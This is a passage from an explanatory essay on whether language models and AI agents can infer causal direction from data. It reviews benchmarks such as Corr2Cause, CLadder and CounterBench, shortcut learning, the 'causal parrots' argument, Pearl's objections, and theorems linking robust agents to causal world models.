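A model that can write and run code can more simply apply SLOPE or an additive-noise test to the two columns, and it will then be as accurate as that method. An AI agent carried out Stienstra's comparison of such methods, so this is clearly feasible. The harder part is judging which method is suitable, whether a variable has been rounded, and when to give no answer because neither direction fits.

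*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) includes a task that tests some of this judgement, but with more than two variables. The data contain X₁, X₂ and two instruments, Z₁ and Z₂. Z₁ directly affects only X₁, and Z₂ directly affects only X₂. If X₁ causes X₂, then Z₁ helps predict both X₁ and X₂, while Z₂ helps predict only X₂. The model has to run both regressions, identify this pattern and infer the causal direction. The evidence comes from the instruments, so a high score would not show that a model can solve the two-variable problem.

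A fair test with two unnamed columns would need to keep the model from guessing the variables from their values. A column of whole numbers between 18 and 90 probably lists people's ages, and a model that has memorised parts of the Tübingen collection might recognise the German altitudes. Rescaling the columns and shuffling the rows would hide most of these clues. The test should also include simulated linear Gaussian pairs, for which no method can determine the causal direction from the data alone. If a model confidently names a cause for those, its confidence on the other pairs is little evidence that its answers are right.

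Researchers disagree about whether language models should supply causal directions. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) argues that they should inspect data, explain assumptions and recommend methods, but leave every arrow to formal algorithms and human experts, because otherwise nobody can tell whether an arrow came from the data or from the model's training text. Srivastava and colleagues favour combining language models with formal algorithms. On the Alzheimer's graph, they used a language model's answer as the starting point for the PC algorithm, a standard constraint-based method, and the F1 score rose to 67%, higher than either achieved alone. An analyst could answer much of the objection by marking which arrows came from the language model, as they would for a human expert's.

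### Corr2Cause

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, created a test called Corr2Cause in which knowledge of the world is no help. Each item lists the correlations and independences among two to six variables with names such as A and B, followed by a causal claim. The model has to decide whether the claim follows. A simple item, slightly reworded, is:

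> There are three variables and no hidden ones. A correlates with C, and B correlates with C. A is independent of B. Claim: A directly causes C.

The claim follows for the same reason that the independence of a car's battery and starter shows that both affect whether it starts. If A and B were instead correlated but independent given C, the claim would not follow, because C could cause both.

With only two variables, no claim in the Corr2Cause data set follows from the correlations, because "A causes B" and "B causes A" are Markov equivalent. The data set therefore rewards a model for not inferring the causal direction from a correlation alone. It does not test whether the model can use other evidence in the joint distribution, such as the shape of the noise.

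About 19% of the claims are valid, and a model that rejected every claim would be right about 85% of the time on the test set. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score for valid claims. Random guessing scored 20.4%, GPT-4 scored 29.1%, and the best of the 17 models they tested scored 33.4%.

After training on more than 200,000 items, a model called RoBERTa-Large scored 94.7%. But its score fell to 55.5% when the researchers reworded the claims, and to 67.9% when they replaced A, B and C with Z, Y and X. The score of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, fell from 89.2% to 31.7% after the change of letters. The letters don't affect the logic, so the models must have learned patterns in the text of the items.

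Later researchers got better results by guiding models through the PC algorithm. The algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that are independent, either overall or given other variables. It then looks for common effects, as in the car example, and works out which other arrows must follow. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) turned these steps into a series of questions. This improved the results of five models, even when the problems were reworded and the variables renamed.

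Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, did something similar with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) reports the highest of these scores for a model without special training on the task:

| Model | Year of test | Help | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | 2023 | None | 29.1% |
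| **DeepSeek-R1** | 2025 | All steps in one prompt | 64.6% |
| **o3-mini** | 2025 | All steps in one prompt | 66.3% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 2025 | A separate prompt for each step | 79.8% |
| **o3-mini** | 2025 | A separate prompt for each step | 83.8% |
| **GLM-5.1** | 2026 | An agent method | 93.2% |

Much of this progress reflects help from people. The prompts in the 2025 tests named the procedure and listed its steps, so the scores measure how reliably the models followed those steps. An ordinary program can follow them without errors, and Jin and colleagues used one to produce the answer key.

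Even so, knowing facts about smoking or altitude cannot explain these scores, because the variables have no meaning. The models may have memorised test items, since the data set is public. The 2026 study makes this less likely. It also tested the agent method on an extended version with 7 to 24 variables, more than any original item has, and the best models still scored 81–82%.

### CLadder

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and another group of co-authors released in 2023, covers all three levels of Pearl's ladder of causation. Each item describes a causal graph in words, gives some probabilities and asks a yes-or-no question. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) explains that the model has to extract the graph from the text and then apply causal inference, such as the do-calculus. The medical example, slightly simplified, would make an item of this kind:

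> Hypertension affects whether patients take a drug and whether they survive. The drug also affects survival. Among patients with hypertension, 70% survive without the drug and 100% with it. Among the others, 31% survive without it and 2% with it. Of all patients, 24% have hypertension. Would taking the drug increase the chance of survival?

As before, the back-door adjustment shows that the drug would lower the overall survival rate, so the answer is no.

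A program generates the items, so researchers can make new ones that no model has seen. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 and tested models from several years. They also trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of decision trees, on superficial features such as the length of the question and whether the first probability is larger than the second:

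| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | 55.5% |
| **GPT-4 (June 2023)** | 71.0% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol, without reasoning** | 84.4% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning** | 93.5% |
| **GPT-5.5, with reasoning** | 94.7% |
| **Random forest** | 86.8% |

The random forest does no causal reasoning, so a score of 87% on CLadder is not evidence of causal reasoning. Comparing the first two probabilities is enough to answer many of the questions about a treatment's effect. This shortcut would fail on the medical item, where survival rises from 70% to 100% in the first group, but CLadder contains very few such cases. For one type of question, the right answer depends only on whether it asks if X affects Y or if X does *not* affect Y.

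Clarke and colleagues think the language models probably learned shortcuts like these from copies of CLadder in their training text. When the researchers removed the background and the causal graph from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Small changes could also have large effects. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but almost never did once the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

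That last result is hard to reconcile with careful reasoning. The other two are weaker evidence, because a model that must answer yes or no has to guess when information is missing. Without the graph, a sensible guess is that the treatment affects the outcome and there is no confounder, which will often give the intended answer. Without the numbers, common sense about the story may help.

Clarke and colleagues also tried CounterBench, a newer test of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. All the commercial models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where guessing gives 50%, while the random forest scored 79.1%. They conclude that success on CLadder does not carry over to similar problems. This may be right, but the prompt asked for a one-word answer, and it is strange that GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning did almost equally badly. Repeating the test with other prompts would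 show whether the format caused the low scores. The random forest's score suggests that CounterBench also has shortcuts.

### The causal parrots argument

Zečević and colleagues offer a general explanation for the successes of language models. By the causal hierarchy theorem, observational data alone cannot answer questions about interventions. Text is observational data in the sense that a model receives it passively, but it can also state causal facts. For example, an encyclopedia states that temperature falls with altitude, so a reader can learn this without seeing a thermometer reading. Observational data of this kind can therefore contain the answers to questions about interventions.

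"Causal Parrots" calls a structural causal model "meta" if its observational distribution contains the answers to interventional questions about another model. In the paper's example, the weather produces the temperature readings, while a different process produces the articles about weather. The paper conjectures that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it is because the fact appeared in its training text and repeating it reduced its training error, and it calls such a model a "causal parrot".

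Proving this would take three steps: finding the source of the causal facts in the training text, showing that repeating them minimises the training error, and showing that models do repeat them. Zečević and colleagues consider the first two largely infeasible, so their experiments address only the third. Feng and colleagues have since provided more direct support in an experiment with invented relations, where they changed the training text and observed the effect on the answers.

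The conjecture works well for questions about names, but less well when the question supplies the facts. For example, Zečević and colleagues told models that one invented thing causes a second and the second causes a third, then asked whether the first causes the third. GPT-4 answered all six questions about "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg" correctly. It can't have read the answers as facts about the world, though an earlier version of the study may have been in its training text. Even if GPT-4 learned the pattern of such arguments from text, applying it to new facts is more than repeating old ones, and people learn rules of inference from text too.

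Models also take context into account. Feng and colleagues asked GPT-4o about causal relations such as rain causing flooding. In one set of questions, it accepted 69% of the relations without context, 92% in scenarios that supported them, and 27% in scenarios that undermined them, such as light rain in a city with good drains. A model that only repeated the most common statement would have given the same answer regardless of context. However, GPT-4o wrote the scenarios itself, and human annotators then checked them.

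Srivastava and colleagues note that most scientific studies combine familiar variables with new ones, so even a model that only recalls established causal relations could save a scientist time. The danger is that its answers about the new variables may sound equally confident.

Several kinds of test could separate recall from reasoning:

| Test | Recall predicts | Reasoning predicts |
|---|---|---|
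| **Swap the headings of the altitude and temperature columns** | The answer follows the headings. | The model notices the conflict with the numbers. |
| **Ask about relations discovered after training** | Accuracy falls. | Accuracy stays the same if the relations are equally hard to infer. |
| **Make a story contradict common sense** | The answer follows common sense. | The answer follows the story. |
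| **Remove essential information and allow "can't tell"** | The model still answers. | The model answers "can't tell". |
| **Change one number that matters** | The answer stays the same. | The answer changes when the calculation requires it. |

GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on events after January 2022 than on earlier ones, as would be expected if they were recalling facts from their training data. But GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 95.2% on the CLadder items that contradict common sense and 94.1% on those with nonsense words, about the same as on ordinary items, so it was not relying on familiar facts about the world. It could still have used a shortcut based on the order of the numbers, which would work equally well on all three kinds of item.

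Changing one number could expose that shortcut. Suppose 60% of patients in the medical item have hypertension instead of 24%. Survival is then about 61% if everyone takes the drug and 54% if nobody does, so the correct answer changes from no to yes. Someone who compared only the first two probabilities would answer yes both times. A model that answers many such pairs of questions correctly, with new stories and the numbers in a random order, must be using the share of patients with hypertension as well as the survival rates.

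## Can a system trained on passive data learn to reason about causes?

Test scores show how well a particular model answers causal questions. Pearl had a more general argument, that no amount of training on passive data could be enough. Passive data are data that a system receives without acting on the process that produces them. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, reasons roughly as follows:

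1. Machine learning systems improve by fitting associations in the data they receive.
2. Associations do not determine the effects of interventions, however much data there is.
3. A learning system therefore cannot answer questions about interventions unless it gets a causal model from outside the data.

Pearl gives the example of a shop that wants to know what would happen if it doubled a price. The shop can't tell from its sales records, because whatever led it to charge more in the past may also have affected demand. Pearl adds that a cleverer training objective wouldn't help, because a system that optimises some property of the observed data is still working with associations. The causal hierarchy theorem supports the claim that associations alone don't determine the effects of interventions.

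### An assumption can replace a causal model

Pearl is right that something must come from outside the data, but it need not be a causal model. An additive-noise method needs only a general assumption about how causes produce effects, and the same assumption can apply to thousands of unrelated pairs of variables.

A network can acquire such an assumption in training without anyone writing it down, as Montagna and colleagues' networks did from simulated pairs. The question is then whether a system's assumption fits the data it is applied to.

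According to the forum post *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, Pearl's position is paradoxical because he says that statistics cannot capture causes, yet shows how to build a causal model out of a standard statistical one. The two recipes for the toy table help resolve this. Both are statistical models that produce the same table, but they imply different results when someone sets a variable. A machine can store either recipe, but it is difficult to know which one is true.

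### Training data can include experiments

Even if learning systems only fit associations, Pearl's conclusion need not follow, because some associations come from experiments. Suppose the records for the toy example include a third column showing whether an experimenter set Y by tossing a coin. X is 1 in 79% of the undisturbed cases with Y = 1, but in only 30% of the cases where the experimenter set Y to 1. A system that only fits associations will learn both numbers, and the second is P(X = 1 given do(Y = 1)).

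Some recorded actions are less informative. In the medical example, doctors decided whether to give the drug based on hypertension, and the records made a harmful drug look helpful. To learn an effect from other people's actions, a system needs cases where the choice did not depend on other causes of the outcome, or a record of what the choice was based on.

Text also contains statements about causes, which led Pearl to revise the argument. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), an interview with his co-author, Pearl said he had not considered that training text might contain causal information. He now thought that the restrictions of the ladder of causation no longer applied to systems that learn from text.

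Pearl had described to ChatGPT a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner on a captain's signal, and asked whether the prisoner would have lived if one soldier had not fired. After some prompting, ChatGPT explained correctly that the other soldier's shot would still have killed him.

Pearl still maintained that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own. He expected it to need the same prompting again for a question with the same structure on another topic, such as inoculations. GPT-5.5 scored equally high on CLadder questions with familiar stories and those with nonsense words. This fits poorly with Pearl's view, although shortcuts may explain the scores.

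Pearl placed reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, at "level one and three-fourths" of the ladder of causation. A chess program can learn which of two moves wins more often, but Pearl said that without a causal model it can't infer anything about a move it has never tried or about the effect of combining two actions.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

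In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a system can generalize beyond the interventions in its training data, and whether an agent could learn to do science by reading about other people's experiments.

Each episode used a new simulated system of five variables, A to E, with randomly chosen causal links. An expert program set each variable in turn and observed the results. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. The learning agent was trained only to predict the expert's actions, a method called behavioural cloning, and never acted itself during training.

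In every training system, D had no effect on E, direct or indirect. In the test systems, E depended mainly on D or on a chain of causes that ran through D. The agent now had to run its own experiments, discover a kind of link it had never seen, and use it.

The agents earned close to the maximum reward. Simple rules can also earn some reward, so the researchers compared the agents' choices with four such rules. One rule repeated whichever experiment had produced the highest value of the goal variable, another selected the experiment that had changed that variable most, and two used correlations. The agents' choices matched the expert strategy significantly better than they matched any of these rules.

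In a second version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The agents experimented on those five even when that combination had never appeared in training.

This is good evidence that passive training can teach more than the causal facts in the training data. The agents had learned a procedure they could apply to new facts. However, they still had to intervene during the test. With two variables, that would mean finding the causal direction by experiment, which doesn't help someone who has only two columns of numbers.

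Explanations in the training data can also resolve ambiguities that actions and rewards don't. In another task, the rewarded object differed from the others in all three of colour, shape and texture, so the rewards didn't show which feature mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning either shape or texture later chose objects by whichever feature their explanations had mentioned.

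The researchers then gave a text version of a related task to Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. In the four worked examples in its prompt, the feature that mattered was always one of the same two of three features. Chinchilla could handle a new case in which the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

The conditions were favourable because the systems were small and had no feedback loops, and expert demonstrations were effectively unlimited. Kosoy and colleagues had earlier found that behavioural cloning did poorly on a different causal task. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes an earlier study in which such agents learned the causal structures in their training data but failed on new ones. Imitation can therefore teach a general strategy for experimenting, but does not always do so.

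### What robust behaviour requires

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must have learned if it copes well with changes in its environment.

The toy table shows why causal direction matters. Suppose a learner has the exact table and must guess X after being told that someone has set Y to 1 in every case. If X causes Y, it should guess 0, because X is still 1 in only 30% of cases. If Y causes X, it should guess 1, because X is now 1 in 79% of cases. The table is the same either way, so the table alone doesn't determine which guess is better.

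In the general setup, a causal graph connects the variables of an environment. An agent makes one decision and receives a score that depends on the decision and some of the variables. The environment can change through local interventions, which set a variable to a fixed value or transform it by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as swapping 0 and 1. It can also change through mixtures, which apply one of several interventions at random. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain. Its regret is the best possible average score minus its own.

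Richens and Everitt proved that for almost all such environments, if an agent has zero regret under every mixture, its decisions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that influence the score. If the regret is small but not zero, the decisions determine an approximate causal model, whose errors grow in proportion to the regret. They also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose low-regret decisions.

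The proof is a procedure for extracting the model from the agent's decisions. Suppose X causes Y as in the toy example, and the agent scores a point for guessing Y correctly without seeing either variable. An observer who doesn't know the mechanism can proceed as follows:

1. Tell the agent that with probability q someone sets X to 1, and otherwise someone sets Y to 0.
2. Raise q from 0 to 1. At first Y is certain to be 0, so the agent guesses 0. At the end Y is 1 with probability 0.9, so the agent guesses 1. It switches when both guesses are equally good, at 0.9q = 0.5, or q ≈ 0.56.
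3. Divide 0.5 by the value of q at the switch. The result is 0.9, which is P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)).
4. Repeat with X set to 0, this time setting Y to 1 in the remaining cases. The switch again comes at about 0.56, which now implies that P(Y = 1 given do(X = 0)) is 0.1.

Setting X changes the distribution of Y, so X is the cause. If Y were the cause, both probabilities would be 0.34. With more variables, the full procedure works backwards from the score, using what it has already found about each variable to learn about that variable's causes.

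An imperfect agent gives a less precise answer. If its regret can be as high as 0.1, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.5 and q = 0.61, so the observer learns only that the first probability is between 0.82 and 1. That range is enough to find the direction here, but the observer could miss a weak effect.

This result supports part of Pearl's argument. He wrote in 2018 that robustness to a changing environment requires a causal model, and Richens and Everitt proved a version of that claim. They point out that learning to predict under such changes "contains a hidden causal discovery problem".

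But an agent could learn the causal model from experiments, text, or data combined with a suitable assumption, so the theorem does not require anyone to supply it. The theorem also does not show that any existing training method produces an agent this robust.

### Objections to the theorem

The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, including those it cannot observe. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer interventions to have learned less of the causal model, but their theorems do not establish how much less. The theorems also do not cover selection bias or other changes that are not interventions.

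The result also requires that the agent's decision not influence the environment. It therefore applies to predicting a disease but not to treating it, and it excludes most of reinforcement learning. Richens and Everitt thought they could remove this restriction. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper that, according to its title, extends the result to hold "even under mediation", meaning that the decision can affect the score through the environment.

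A post on the forum LessWrong, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that real agents have to notice changes through their senses, while the paper's agents are told about them. A co-author of the paper replied that unknown changes are harder to cope with than known ones, so an agent that can cope with them must know at least as much as one that is told. The reply is sound, but few real agents are likely to do well under such a wide range of unannounced changes.

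The post also argues that "world model" is a misleading term, because the theorem is about behaviour. An observer can reconstruct a causal graph from the agent's decisions, but that doesn't show that the agent contains such a graph or uses it. In the guessing example, an agent that had memorised the switching points would pass. The observer also chooses the variables, so the same person's answers might yield one graph about sodium and blood pressure and another about diet and life expectancy. This objection seems right, because the theorem shows only that the causal information is somewhere in the agent's policy, not that the agent reasons with it.

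### Agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem about agents that handle many goals in one environment whose rules don't change. The agent fully observes the environment's state and can change it by acting. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of success on each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

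Such an agent's choices determine the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 for goals of 10 steps and 0.07 for goals of 100 steps. The proof gives the agent either-or goals and infers from its choice which option is more likely to succeed. Agents that optimize only the immediate result of their next action are an exception, because they can act perfectly without their choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

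The researchers tested the idea in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the extracted model was still accurate on average. The theorem covers only fully observed environments, although a later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), appears from its title to extend it.

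A world model of this kind need not include the causal direction between two variables that occur together. Suppose each step draws a new pair of values for X and Y from the toy table. An agent that has to wait until both are 1 needs to know how often that happens, but not which variable is the cause. It needs the direction only if someone sets one of the variables. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. An AI agent's skill at long tasks is therefore not, by itself, evidence that it could solve the cause-effect problem.

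### Agents that choose their own experiments

Current AI agents can often run code, operate simulators and control equipment, so in those settings they are no longer limited to passively received data. Several studies from 2026 tested how well they use these abilities.

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave people and language models a machine that lights up when the right objects are on it. Two of four objects mattered for the language models. Under an "or" rule either was enough, and under an "and" rule the machine needed both. Participants chose which combinations to test, then named the objects and the rule:

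| Fully correct | "And" rule | "Or" rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Adults** | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| **GPT-5** | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| **DeepSeek-reasoner** | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| **DeepSeek-chat** | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 was right more often than the average adult, though the best adults needed fewer tests. A second group of adults watched the tests that the first group chose. Under the "and" rule, 45% of these observers identified the right objects, compared with 69% of those who chose the tests. Both groups saw the same evidence, so the difference cannot come from the information in the data, which is the subject of Pearl's argument. People apparently learn more from tests that answer their own questions.

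Finding a whole causal graph is harder. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents studied imaginary crystals whose properties influenced one another through hidden, randomly chosen equations. The agents could read earlier measurements and adjust some properties of one crystal. They then had to predict another crystal's resonance frequency and write down the causal graph.

With six variables and no interventions, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but the F1 score of its graphs was only 0.47. When it could also intervene, the F1 score rose to 0.80, while its prediction accuracy fell to 80%. Correct predictions were therefore poor evidence that the model had found the right causes.

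The agents often stopped too soon, typically leaving about half of their permitted interventions unused. The unsuccessful ones tended to submit equations that contradicted their own measurements. Asking GPT-5-mini to check its equations against the data before answering raised its accuracy on four-variable problems from 48% to 60%.

Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, used linear Gaussian systems, where observation alone often cannot determine the direction of an arrow. A version of the PC algorithm that chose its own interventions had an F1 score of 42.7% for directed arrows, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 31.7% and GPT-5.4 at 22.9%. Random graphs scored 23.6%, partly because the true graphs had so many arrows that guesses were often right. The researchers therefore present these results as a check of the benchmark rather than a verdict on the models. Statistical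 tools often made the models decline to answer more frequently but did not lead them to choose more useful interventions.

In other settings, agents are as limited as any statistician. An agent cannot change the temperature at a German weather station in 1961, and running code on the two columns of data does not affect the process that produced them. An agent could simulate the German climate and experiment on the simulation, but it would discover only the causal directions it had programmed in.
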